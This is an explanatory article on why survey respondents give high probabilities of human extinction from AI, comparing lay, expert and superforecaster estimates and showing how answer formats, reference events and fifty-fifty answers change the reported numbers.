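# Why the public gives high probabilities of human extinction from AI, and what the numbers mean

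## The estimates to be explained

Human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) would mean AI systems causing the death of everyone or almost everyone alive, through accident, misuse or the pursuit of goals their makers never intended. There are no past cases to count, so any estimate of its probability is a judgement. Since 2022 researchers have collected such judgements from three groups. Domain experts work on a particular danger, such as AI or nuclear war. Superforecasters have a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions. Lay respondents are survey participants with neither that expertise nor that record.

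Members of the public often give high probabilities of human extinction from AI. In a 2023 survey of US adults the median was about 15%, some forty times the median among superforecasters in a large tournament the year before. For a long time only a small circle took an interest in these estimates, which insiders call "p(doom)". That changed in September 2026, when a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, drew over 110 million views. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that millions of people then discovered that AI researchers themselves discuss odds of 10%, 20% or more. The public now sees these percentages in the news as well as in questionnaires, so it has become more important to understand what people mean by them.

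### Probabilities, odds and averages

A probability runs from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), and people usually state it as a percentage. A probability of 2% is 0.02, or 1 in 50. Odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not, or p/(1 − p). A probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1 to 1, and 2% to odds of 1 to 49. The two numbers are nearly equal for rare events but differ greatly for likely ones (90% is odds of 9 to 1).

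Statisticians can estimate a person's chance of being killed by lightning in a given year by counting the deaths and dividing by the population. There are no such counts for human extinction, so a person who puts its probability at 2% is stating a degree of belief, roughly that it is as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of fifty.

The gap between two people's probabilities can be measured in percentage points or as a ratio, and near zero the two measures give very different impressions. A fall from 52% to 50% would change few people's plans. A fall from 2.0001% to 0.0001% is also two points, but it reduces the danger from about 1 in 50 to 1 in a million, and an insurer pricing by risk alone would charge about 20,000 times less. Percentage points suit election forecasts, but they hide most of the disagreement about extinction. Ratios, however, can make two people who both consider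 an event practically impossible look far apart.

The figure reported from a survey also depends on how the answers are summarized. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. If ten people answered 0, 1, 1, 1, 10, 20, 30, 50, 50 and 97%, the median would be 15%, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers. The mean would be 26%, because the three highest answers make up about three quarters of the total. The most common answer would be 1%. All three summaries would be correct, but they could lead to very different newspaper headlines. If the last person had said 57% instead of 97%, the mean would fall to 22% and the median would stay the same. The median would also still be 15% if the three people who answered 1% had said one in a billion.

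### The 2022 tournament and its public survey

The most careful comparison of the three groups comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI and 15 in long-run risks generally, and the rest worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks. Participants first made forecasts in private, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In later stages, superforecasters and experts exchanged arguments with each other. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study that used the results to estimate future biological risks.

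Participants estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or to reduce the world's population below 5,000, by 2030, 2050 and 2100, according to a joint post by Hadshar and the institute. A separate set of questions covered catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Organisers normally wait to see what happens before rewarding forecasters, but that doesn't work for a question about 2100, especially if humanity has gone extinct by then. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say and earned rewards for getting that right. Participants could also win prizes for good written arguments.

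Alongside the tournament, the institute asked several hundred members of the public some of the same questions. Williams, in another of the institute's joint posts, describes them as college graduates, largely from the United Kingdom and the United States. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The institute did not ask them to debate or write down their reasons. The table shows the three groups' median answers for 2100, with each percentage converted to a "1 in X" chance for comparison.

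| Group | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Extinction from any cause by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Public survey (college graduates) | 2% (1 in 50) | 5% (1 in 20) |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% (about 1 in 260) | 1% (1 in 100) |
| Domain experts | 3% (about 1 in 33) | 6% (about 1 in 17) |

The 3% expert figure is the median estimate of 29 AI specialists, while the 6% figure covers experts of every kind.

In both columns, the public's estimate is higher than the superforecasters' and lower than the experts'. Its AI figure is about five times the superforecasters' and two thirds of the experts'. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, recalled first suspecting that the tournament had taught nothing, because random people on the internet had produced much the same numbers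 with far less effort. If the public's AI figure is an exaggeration, the AI specialists' figure is a larger one.

On two other questions, the public was much more pessimistic than both the experts and the superforecasters. Williams reports that the graduates' median estimate for the year humanity would die out was 2500, compared with 6261 for the experts and 15,000 for the superforecasters. The graduates expected 9 billion more people to be born, while the experts expected 135 billion and the superforecasters 500 billion.

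The AI experts and superforecasters in the tournament did not resolve their disagreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. In the private first stage, the experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had roughly halved, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that, measured as a ratio, the estimates had not converged much.

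The size of the disagreement also depends on the date in the question. For extinction from AI by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.0001% and the AI experts' was 0.02%, a difference of about 0.02 percentage points and a ratio of 200. For extinction by 2050, the medians were 0.03% and 1.1%, a difference of about 1.1 points and a ratio of about 37. Over longer periods, the groups were further apart in percentage points but closer in ratio. Any statement of how much they disagree therefore needs to specify the date and whether it refers to the difference or the ratio.

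### A median of 15% among US adults

The figure of 15% comes from an online poll that Rethink Priorities, a think tank, carried out on 2 and 3 June 2023. The 2,407 US adults included in the analysis typed in a percentage for the likelihood that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The analysts then used a statistical model to estimate how answers varied with age, education, party and other traits, and projected the results onto the US adult population.

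The projected median was 15% and the mean 26%. The most common answer was around 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would say there was no chance. (The ten invented respondents above imitate this distribution.) Rethink Priorities warned that the average might mislead readers about what the public thinks, and that showing the whole spread of answers would be more faithful than any single figure. The warning is fair, because "Americans see a one in four chance of extinction" and "Americans most often see a one in a hundred chance" both describe this poll, and a reader given only one of them would not guess the other. When Elsey and Moss (2024) returned to their earlier result in *British public perception of existential risks*, they cited the 15% median and the 1% most common answer in the same sentence.

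The median is still more than seven times the 2% from the tournament's public survey, for what looks like the same question about the same year. With 2,407 respondents, sampling error cannot explain a gap that large, and neither can the recruitment platform, since both surveys used Prolific. But the samples differed. The tournament's survey sampled college graduates, largely from two countries, while the later survey sampled US adults at every level of education and weighted the results to match the population. The tournament also closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, whereas the later survey took place the following June, when AI was constantly in the news.

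The tournament's question counted a world of fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. This slightly broader definition should have raised the graduates' answers, so it cannot explain why they were lower. The rest of each questionnaire may explain the gap better. The graduates also gave a probability for extinction from all causes together, and someone who has just put that total at 5% cannot consistently give AI more than 5%. The US respondents gave no such total. Their questionnaire, which took about four minutes, also showed them a public statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The statement may have made a high number seem more reasonable. These explanations are conjecture, because the two surveys differ in all these respects at once and comparing them cannot show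 which difference affected the answers. Rethink Priorities itself expected answers to be "very susceptible" to how the question was asked and to the response options.

Other survey answers make the 15% harder to take at face value. In the same poll, an estimated 68% of adults said they worried at most a little in daily life about the negative effects of AI. In 2024, Elsey and Moss asked about 1,450 British adults to name the three likeliest causes of human extinction within a century, without giving them a list to choose from. Only about 9% mentioned AI. The British survey sampled different people, and naming a top-three cause is not the same as giving a probability. Still, the result suggests that many people who can give a percentage when asked about extinction from AI would not have raised the subject themselves.

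### The 2026 panel

More recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The public group had about 1,400 members in the early rounds, and the institute weights their answers to match the US population. Many of them had been especially engaged participants in previous research, so they are probably more practised respondents than those of 2022 or 2023.

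In the ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the probability that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports estimates of 35% from the public, 62% from the median expert and 70% from the median superforecaster. The superforecasters, who were the least alarmed group in 2022, gave the highest estimate here, and the public gave the lowest.

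The event is far milder than extinction. A power grid failure or a large cyberattack could meet the threshold, and both were among the causes that forecasters mentioned most often. Someone can consistently think such an accident likely and human extinction very unlikely. The public's estimates differed much less between the two events than the superforecasters' did. The superforecasters gave 0.38% for extinction and 70% for the lesser event, a factor of about 180, while the public gave 2% and 35%, a factor of about 18. The comparison is rough, since the people, the years and the time limits all differ. But the public gave the lower estimate for the lesser event in 2026, which counts against the simple idea that lay respondents are more frightened of AI than forecasters and so add something to every answer.

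The ninth round asked about an event between these extremes, a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The institute's summary gives the experts' median probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 as 2% if AI develops slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it develops rapidly. It gives no figure for the public. The graduates of 2022 therefore remain the only lay group whose published medians for extinction, or anything near it, can be set beside those of superforecasters and experts who answered the same questions.

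### What "overestimate" requires

Nobody can tell whether an estimate of the probability of extinction from AI is too high, because nobody knows the true probability. Death records show whether people overestimate the risk of being killed by lightning. If a forecaster has answered hundreds of questions, one can check whether about seven in ten of the events they put at 70% happened. Neither method works for a single event such as human extinction by 2100. If humanity survives the century, that will be compatible with both a 0.38% forecast and a 15% forecast, and will favour the lower one only slightly.

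So the superforecasters' median can serve only as a comparison. It is a good one in that the superforecasters have a record of accuracy, spent a long time on the questions and had money at stake. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* even treats the tournament's forecasts as the gold standard for biological catastrophe, while granting that they may be wrong. But the superforecasters earned their record mostly on short-range political and economic questions, and Hadshar notes that there is limited evidence that their skill carries over to technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a journal article on the tournament, also acknowledges limits on how well even skilled forecasters can predict such events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters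 get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the first tournament questions to come due, but those concern the near term.

The figure of 0.38% is also four years old, and it depends partly on a guess about when powerful AI would arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1% with that assumption and 0.225% without it. Their expectations in 2022 about how soon such AI would arrive therefore explain part of the gap between them and more worried groups.

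Whether, and by how much, the public overestimates the risk depends on which forecasters it is compared with. The graduates' 2% is about five times the figure for all superforecasters, and 23 times the median of 0.088% for the 16 superforecasters who did best at reciprocal scoring. It is a third lower than the AI experts' figure. The 16 Superforecasters' high scores are limited evidence that they judge the world well, because, as Hadshar points out, the superforecasters' advantage lay in predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members had often discussed forecasts together. Karger said in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that nobody yet knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that all the tournament's figures might be too high or too low.

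Some errors can be found without knowing the right answers, because the answers people gave contradict each other. The graduates, for example, put the number of future births at 9 billion. At the present rate of roughly 130 million births a year, the world would reach that number in about 70 years, yet the graduates' median date for extinction was almost five centuries away. The clearest case concerns AI. When the institute asked the public again, this time for a "1 in X" chance and with examples of rare events alongside, the median for extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. These figures differ by a factor of 600,000, so whatever the true probability is, at least one of them is off by a factor of 770 or more.

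## How the answer format changes the number

The fall from 2% to 1 in 30 million comes from a follow-up survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the tournament. The institute went back to its sample of 912 college graduates and first showed them ten reference events with known probabilities, for comparison. These included a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The graduates then estimated each risk by filling in X in the phrase "a 1-in-X chance".

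Respondents' median probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. This is a 750,000-fold drop (15 million divided by 20), larger than the 600,000-fold drop for AI. Their estimates of catastrophe also fell steeply. With about 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance that AI kills everyone amounts to 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance amounts to about 270. A cost-benefit analysis could reach opposite conclusions depending on which figure it used.

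The change of format shifted both medians by almost six orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but it hardly changed the relation between them. The median for AI was two fifths of the median for all causes under percentages, and half under the one-in-X format. The graduates as a group still treated AI as a large part of the total danger, though ratios between medians need not match what any one person thought.

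Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the survey grew out of a suspicion that people who give a low probability often do not know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, or between 5% and 1 in a million. On this view, they have a sense that the event is unlikely, and the questionnaire has a good deal of influence over which number comes to mind.

### The crowded end of the percentage scale

On a scale from 0 to 100, probabilities that people meet every day take up most of the room, and all probabilities below 1% have to fit into one hundredth of it. *The Improbability Scale* proposes making rare events easier to compare by replacing a probability p with −log₁₀(p), so that each additional point means an event is ten times less likely. Rolling a seven with two dice scores 0.8. The table shows the graduates' answers and some of their reference events on both scales.

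| Event or answer | Chance | Distance from zero on a one-metre line | −log₁₀(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin lands tails | 1 in 2 | 50 cm | 0.3 |
| Extinction from any cause, percentage answer | 1 in 20 | 5 cm | 1.3 |
| Extinction from AI, percentage answer | 1 in 50 | 2 cm | 1.7 |
| Lowest whole percentage above zero | 1 in 100 | 1 cm | 2.0 |
| Death by lightning, lifetime | 1 in 300,000 | 0.003 mm | 5.5 |
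| Newborn becomes US president | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 mm | 7.0 |
| Extinction from any cause, one-in-X answer | 1 in 15 million | 0.00007 mm | 7.2 |
| Extinction from AI, one-in-X answer | 1 in 30 million | 0.00003 mm | 7.5 |

No one could mark the probabilities in the last four rows by hand on such a line. A respondent who types a percentage can enter them, but only with decimals; 1 in 30 million, for example, is about 0.0000033%. In the one-in-X format, the same answer is a 3 followed by seven zeros, and typing another zero divides the stated probability by ten. Unlike the equivalent "0.0001 per cent", "one in a million" is also a stock phrase for something that will not happen.

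Many questionnaires accept only whole numbers, so 1% is the lowest answer available to anyone who does not want to call the event impossible. Kube, Kelley and colleagues (2026) used such a scale in a study of drug side effects, *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*. They told 244 people about four fictional medicines, with side effects that occurred in 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of cases, and after each one asked the participants to rate their own risk from 0 to 100. Because the scale recorded only whole numbers, participants could not give the stated risk for the two rarest side effects. Someone who accepted the figure of 0.01% had to choose between 0, meaning no risk, and 1, a hundred times the stated risk. Participants' answers were generally higher than the stated risks, so the scale was probably not the only thing inflating them, but the researchers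 consider it an important limitation for the two rarest side effects.

A person who thinks extinction from AI is possible but very unlikely faces the same choice between 0% and 1%. If they think the chance is one in a million, an answer of 1% overstates it by a factor of 10,000. Even when the answer box accepts decimals, respondents may not think to use them. Some of the US adults who answered 0% in the 2023 poll may have held the same opinion as some who answered 1%, but rounded down instead of up.

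How much a floor can explain depends on where the median lies. The graduates' median for AI was 2%, so at least half of them had answered 2% or less (0%, 1% or 2% in whole numbers). If most of these people meant that the probability was tiny, a format that allowed smaller answers would make the median fall sharply, even if everyone who had answered 5% or 20% gave the same answer again. For example, if 51 people in a hundred say 1 in 30 million and the other 49 say 10%, the median is 1 in 30 million but the mean is still 4.9%. The factor of 600,000 therefore measures how far the median moved, and a typical respondent's answer may have moved much less or much more.

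The 1% floor explains very little of the 15% median among US adults in 2023, because rounding an answer up from one in a million to 1% still leaves it far below 15%.

### Format or examples

The institute changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so it is unclear which of the two lowered the estimates. People who have just read that lightning kills 1 person in 300,000 may start from that figure and adjust, which psychologists call anchoring. A percentage box may also anchor people, since the range from 0 to 100 brings to mind numbers such as 5, 20 and 50. The graduates were also answering for the second time, a third change that commentary on the result tends to overlook. Seeing the question again beside a list of rare events may have suggested to some of them that their earlier answers had been too high.

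Commentators proposed an experiment to separate the effect of the format from that of the examples. One group would use percentages but see rare events, namely death by lightning (0.0003%) and a newborn becoming president (0.00001%). Another would use the one-in-X format but see only fairly common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6), two people in a room of ten sharing a birthday (1 in 9) or a person dying in a car accident in their lifetime (1 in 100). If the examples caused the fall in estimates, the first group should give tiny probabilities, and if the format caused it, the second group should. Adding two groups for the remaining combinations would also show whether format and examples reinforce each other.

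The commentators disagreed about the likely result. One thought that a list of very rare events would affect answers more than any change of notation. Another expected the notation to matter even with few examples, because people see one-in-X odds mostly for lotteries and freak accidents, and percentages mostly for elections and other events that could well happen. This second commentator felt that 0.1% was a low estimate of extinction and one in a thousand was a high one, though the two are equal.

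Research on medical risks has tested the effect of answer format without any examples. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021) asked British adults to estimate how likely each of five fictional people was to die after catching the disease. Some participants typed a percentage. Others typed the number of deaths they expected among 100 people exactly like that person, or among 1,000. Average estimates were highest as percentages, lower out of 100 and lowest out of 1,000. The same number means the same thing as a percentage and as a count out of 100, so the gap between those two formats shows that wording alone can shift an estimate.

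The experiment makes it likely that the answer format contributed to the institute's result, but it doesn't show how much, or that wording can shift an estimate by a factor of 600,000. Freeman and colleagues describe the effects across their experiments as generally small. However, their design could not have captured a very large fall, because someone who answers with a whole number of deaths out of 1,000 cannot give an estimate between zero and 1 in 1,000. Also, none of their participants filled in X.

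### How large "1 in X" feels

However, most studies of the one-in-X format find that it makes risks seem larger. In a second experiment, Freeman and colleagues told participants the risk of death, at five levels from 0.1% to 20%, and asked them to rate it on an unnumbered slider from "very low risk" to "very high risk", scored from 0 to 100. For risks of 1% and above, people who read "1 in X" gave ratings about 30 points higher than people who read the matching percentage. At 0.1% the format had a weaker effect. Kube and colleagues found a similar pattern for side effects. Participants expected a higher personal risk after reading a frequency such as 1 in 100 than after reading the matching percentage, except for the rarest side effect, at 1 in 10,000, where the format made no significant difference.

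Part of the effect seems to come from the number 1 itself. *"1-in-X" bias* (Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon, 2018) gives the example that 1 in 12 seems more probable to people than 3 in 36. According to Pighin (2023), researchers have repeatedly observed this in different populations, languages and contexts, although its size varies and some replication attempts have found no clear effect. One possible reason is that "1 in 12" makes people picture a single unlucky person in a small group. *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication* (Savadori and Pighin, 2025) summarises experiments in which participants rated one-in-X ratios as easier to picture and said that examples came to mind more easily, although they did not come up with the examples any faster.

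These findings can be reconciled with the institute's survey, in which graduates gave far lower numbers in the one-in-X format, because these participants were reading a probability and the graduates were writing one. A format that makes a given number feel bigger should lead people to write smaller numbers. If 1 in 1,000 feels more threatening than 0.1%, someone who wants to convey a faint worry might write 0.1% when asked for a percentage, but 1 in 100,000 in the one-in-X format. The two experiments by Freeman and colleagues fit this account, since percentages drew the highest estimates from people who had to supply a number and the lowest ratings from people who read one.

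Still, the reading experiments make it doubtful that perceived size explains most of the fall. The format had the least effect on the smallest risks, and by 1 in 10,000 Kube and colleagues could no longer detect any. The graduates' median for AI was 3,000 times smaller than that. Perhaps the effect returns at lower probabilities, but these studies give no evidence that it does.

Confusion about X may also have contributed. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review of how to present numbers to the public, warns that readers comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think 1 in 700 is more likely because 700 is the larger number. A respondent who made this mistake would express great alarm by writing a huge X, which the analysts would record as a tiny probability. If most of the graduates had done this, the medians would probably have been in the wrong order,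 with extinction from AI more likely than extinction from all causes together. They were in the right order, so probably only a minority made the mistake. Comparing each person's values of X with the percentages they gave earlier would show how large that minority was.

### Removing the smallest examples

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a further test, in which the institute surveyed the public again with a different list of reference events that left out the least likely ones. Several respondents then chose the lowest probability still on the list as their answer for extinction from AI, so for some people the answer depended on where the list ended. Karger gave no new median and no count beyond "several", so this test cannot show how much of the original fall came from the examples.

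Karger saw two ways to read this. Respondents may be badly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they state do not match how often such things happen. If so, they know so little about the difference between a thousandth and a ten-millionth that they borrow whatever number they are shown. Or they may be using the list to rank the risk. Someone who picks the last item could mean "as unlikely as anything you have mentioned", and would pick the last item of any other list too. Such a respondent has a clear opinion but no particular probability in mind. Karger was not sure how to treat these people's answers.

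A further survey could test the two readings. If the institute added much rarer events to the list, down to one in many billions, people who meant "the least likely thing here" would choose the new lowest number, while people who were only borrowing a number from the list might choose any number on it. The survey could also ask about a few other outlandish events. A respondent who gives the lowest number to extinction from AI, an alien landing and a royal family winning the lottery twice is using the bottom of the list as a category for things not worth worrying about.

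People can also use the percentage scale to send the same kind of message. Karger recalled a *New York Times* podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Khan said she was optimistic but that the chance was not zero, and put it at perhaps 15%, which was also the median among US adults in the 2023 poll. She apparently meant 15% as a low number, and it is low on a scale that runs to 100, but it sounds alarming to people who think about extinction in fractions of a per cent.

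Reference events can also raise people's estimates. In the same interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a given person in the United States will die of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. Karger then mentioned that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, and Rodriguez, reasoning that stings probably kill more people than lightning does, moved up to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000. The example made the estimate much more accurate because Rodriguez had some idea of how the two dangers compare. Karger cautioned that nobody knew whether examples help on average. They are harder to use for extinction, because hardly anyone has a sound basis for saying whether it is more or less likely than death by lightning, and a person without one can do little except give a number close to the example.

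### Does the public believe 1 in 30 million?

The graduates had more information when they gave the lower answer, and they no longer had to choose between zero and a number in the range of an election forecast. Anyone who had written 1% only because they had no smaller option could now correct it. For those people, the lower answer is probably the better report, at least in the sense that "far below 1%" is closer to what they think than "1%" is.

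The figure of 1 in 30 million may also depend on the list of events people were shown. The later test suggests that some of the same people would have named a higher probability with a shorter list, and there is no reason to think that the original ten events were the right ones for bringing out their beliefs. If an answer of 2% is suspect because the scale made it easy to give, then an answer of one in tens of millions is suspect for the same reason, since the list included a 1-in-10-million event. In a joint post with the institute about its plans for further research, Morris treats it as an open question whether even top forecasters can tell a probability of 0.001% from one of 0.000001%, which differ by a factor of only 1,000.

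The lower answers also fit badly with the graduates' median date for human extinction, the year 2500. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction by 2500, and assumes the risk is the same every year, should put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 11%. That is twice the graduates' percentage answer and more than a million times their one-in-X answer. An answer of 1 in 15 million would fit the 2500 date only if the graduates expected almost no danger in this century and a great deal in the next four, and it seems unlikely that hundreds of people would share that view.

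The figure of 1 in 15 million is also less cautious and sensible than it may appear. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, it is about 1 in 1.2 billion per year. At that rate humanity could expect to survive for over a billion years, about a thousand times as long as a typical mammal species. Very few of the graduates can have meant to predict this. They were filling in a blank, and writing a number with six or seven zeros is as natural a way to say "it won't happen" in that format as answering 1% is in the other.

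Many of the graduates probably regard extinction from AI by 2100 as very unlikely, since at least half gave an answer of 2% or less in one survey and at least half gave one below the odds for lightning in the other. We can't tell from their answers whether "very unlikely" means one in a thousand or one in a billion, and many of them may never have had a view on that. The result is also weak evidence about the US adults polled in 2023, who were not asked a one-in-X question.

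## When "50%" means "I do not know"

A respondent who has never formed a view on human extinction still has to enter a percentage, and 50 is a tempting choice. In everyday speech, "fifty-fifty" can mean either that two outcomes are equally likely or that the speaker has no idea. An analyst who finds a 50 in the data cannot tell which the respondent meant. This ambiguity does little harm in an election survey, because 50% is close to most sensible answers. In a survey about extinction from AI, a 50 that means "no idea" is counted as an estimate about 130 times the superforecasters' median.

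People answer 50 very often in surveys on other subjects. *What can we learn from the fifties?* (Gouret, 2015) collects examples, mostly from the Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of older Americans. In 1998, 32% of those who estimated the chance of double-digit inflation within the next ten years said 50. About a quarter gave the same answer for a major economic depression, and about a quarter for their own chance of living to 75. Some of them surely meant it, since plenty of people have roughly even odds of reaching 75, but the answer is harder to take literally when the event is rare.

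### An effect of the blank box

In the 1990s, several surveys asked people to estimate the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer or from smoking. The answers had a "blip" at 50 that looked out of place. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, ran two studies to find its cause. The blip appeared when people answered open-ended questions, which required them to produce a number themselves, and disappeared when they were given a scale with the possible answers written out.

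Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin concluded that the blip is a response artifact, meaning that it comes from how the question is asked. When given a blank box, some people think about the event in words, settle on "fifty-fifty" to mean that they don't know, and write 50. A printed scale makes them think in numbers from the start and shows them that 50 is halfway between impossible and certain, which may be far from where they would place the chance of breast cancer.

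Changing the scale does not teach anyone about cancer, so a person who stops answering 50% when shown a scale cannot have firmly believed it. But a person who knew nothing before still knows nothing, so the new answer may be just as uninformed and harder to recognize as such.

In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) later tested whether scales improve the answers or merely spread them out. They asked a nationally representative Dutch sample for the probability of dying, getting the flu and other health events. Some participants typed a number, others clicked on a line running from 0% to 100%, and a third group used the same line with a magnifier that appeared after the click. Both lines produced fewer 50s, especially among people with low numeracy, and fewer 0s and 100s. Answers from all three groups correlated with people's health and behaviour, and where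 the formats differed, the lines seemed to do slightly better.

The improvement was small, so people who had been guessing were apparently still guessing when they used the scale. The scale also removed zeros as well as 50s, so it could raise or lower an average. In the 2023 poll of US adults, a visual scale might have raised some of the zeros and lowered some of the 50s.

### Questions that draw more 50s

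The wording of a question also affects how many people answer 50. In *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000) studied a large sample of adolescents and adults. They found fewer 50s when they asked about a percentage of a population, as in "What percentage of smokers die of lung cancer?", than when they asked about the risk to one individual, as in "What is the chance that this smoker will die of lung cancer?" People answered 50 more often when they felt they had less control over the event. Children, less educated adults and less numerate respondents were also more likely to answer 50.

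If these patterns carry over to human extinction, questions about it are especially likely to draw answers of 50 that mean "I do not know". There is only one human species, so researchers would have to invent a population of imaginary worlds to ask what percentage of such species die out by 2100. Hardly any respondents have control over what AI companies build. The finding about education may also help explain why the median was 2% among the college graduates and 15% among US adults, since the US sample probably contained more people inclined to answer 50. The calculation below shows how much difference that could make to a median.

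### Asking people what they meant

Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then to say whether they had given a good estimate or did not know the chances. People were more likely to choose "don't know" after answering 50% than after other answers. People with less education or lower numeracy were more likely to answer 50%, and not knowing the chances accounted for this link in the statistical analysis.

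The researchers also compared the answers with facts about the respondents. Someone who is old, has several diseases and often sees specialists should, on average, give a lower chance of surviving the decade. Answers that people had marked as "don't know" correlated less strongly with these facts than other answers did, but this does not show that they contain no information.

The Health and Retirement Study added a follow-up question in 2008 for people who answered 50%. Interviewers asked for the chance that a fund of leading US shares would be worth more in a year's time, and 3,399 people said 50%. They then asked these people whether they thought a rise and a fall were about equally likely or were just unsure. According to Gouret, 2,124 of them (62%) said they were unsure. All 3,399 could have said "don't know" to the first question, as about 3,000 others did, so offering that option evidently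 does not eliminate fifty-fifty answers.

Gouret's own test checks whether people's answers are consistent with each other, rather than relying on what people say about them. It uses a telephone survey from 1999 to 2001 in which Americans imagined putting $1,000 into a share fund. They first gave the lowest and highest amounts the investment might be worth a year later, and then the percent chance that it would be worth more than various sums. Suppose someone gives a range of $600 to $1,100, and the interviewer first asks about $500. A person who thinks the investment could hardly fall below $600 should be nearly certain that it will be worth more than $500, so an answer of 50% contradicts the range they just gave. Gouret counts such an answer as uninformative, even after allowing a 10% chance that the outcome lies below the stated lowest amount.

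By this test, at least 65% of the answers of 50 carried no information, though the share ranged from 55% to 71% depending on the survey wave and sample. The 65% figure is a minimum because the test works only when the first sum lies outside the range the respondent gave, as it did for 878 of the 1,231 people in the larger sample. Of those 878, 150 (17%) answered 50. If people with no real view were equally common among the other 353, they would account for about 60 of the 86 answers of 50 in that group, and the total uninformative share would be close to 90%. This extrapolation goes beyond Gouret's deliberately cautious claim.

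In the larger sample, 38% of the answers that failed the same test were numbers other than 50, mostly multiples of five or ten. Throwing out every 50 would therefore discard some real opinions and keep many guesses. For example, someone who answers 20% for extinction from AI may also be guessing.

Gouret's method for stock prices needs a quantity with a lowest and a highest value, so it cannot be applied directly to extinction. A rough equivalent is to ask about several causes of extinction. If each question asks how likely one cause is to be the main cause, the probabilities for AI, nuclear war and pandemics cannot add up to more than 100%, because humanity can die out only once. A respondent who answers 50% to all three gives a total of 150%, and is more likely to mean "no idea" each time than to believe the figures.

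### What the 50s do to an average

Fifty-fifty answers affect the mean far more than the median. Suppose 20 of 100 respondents answer 50% because they don't know, and the other 80 give answers averaging 4%. The mean of all 100 is (20 × 50 + 80 × 4) / 100, or 13.2%, more than three times the average for the other 80.

If the 80 all answered below 50, the median of the full list falls between the 50th and 51st lowest answers, which is the 62.5th percentile of the 80 (50/80). For example, if 30 of them answered 1%, 25 answered 2%, 15 answered 4% and 10 answered 18%, their average is the required 4%, and the median is 2% for both the 80 and all 100.

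The table keeps the other answers in these proportions and varies the share of respondents who say 50 for "don't know".

| Share saying 50 for "don't know" | Mean of all answers | Percentile of the other answers at which the median falls | Median of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | 50th | 2% |
| 10% | 8.6% | 56th | 2% |
| 20% | 13.2% | 62.5th | 2% |
| 30% | 17.8% | 71st | 4% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 83rd | 4% |
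| 45% | 24.7% | 91st | 18% |

The mean rises by 4.6 percentage points for every tenth of the sample that answers "50%" to mean "I do not know". The median hardly moves until the 50s approach half of all answers, and then it jumps. The jump could come earlier if the other answers were spread differently, especially if many of them lay between 10% and 40%.

### Redistributing the surplus

*What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) offers two procedures for correcting open-ended answers that have already been collected. Both infer how many people would have answered 50 on an explicit numeric scale, then redistribute any 50s beyond that number over other answers. The researchers validated both procedures on some of their own earlier data before applying them to judgements from specialists in groundwater pollution and its clean-up, so they evidently thought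 the problem could affect experts too.

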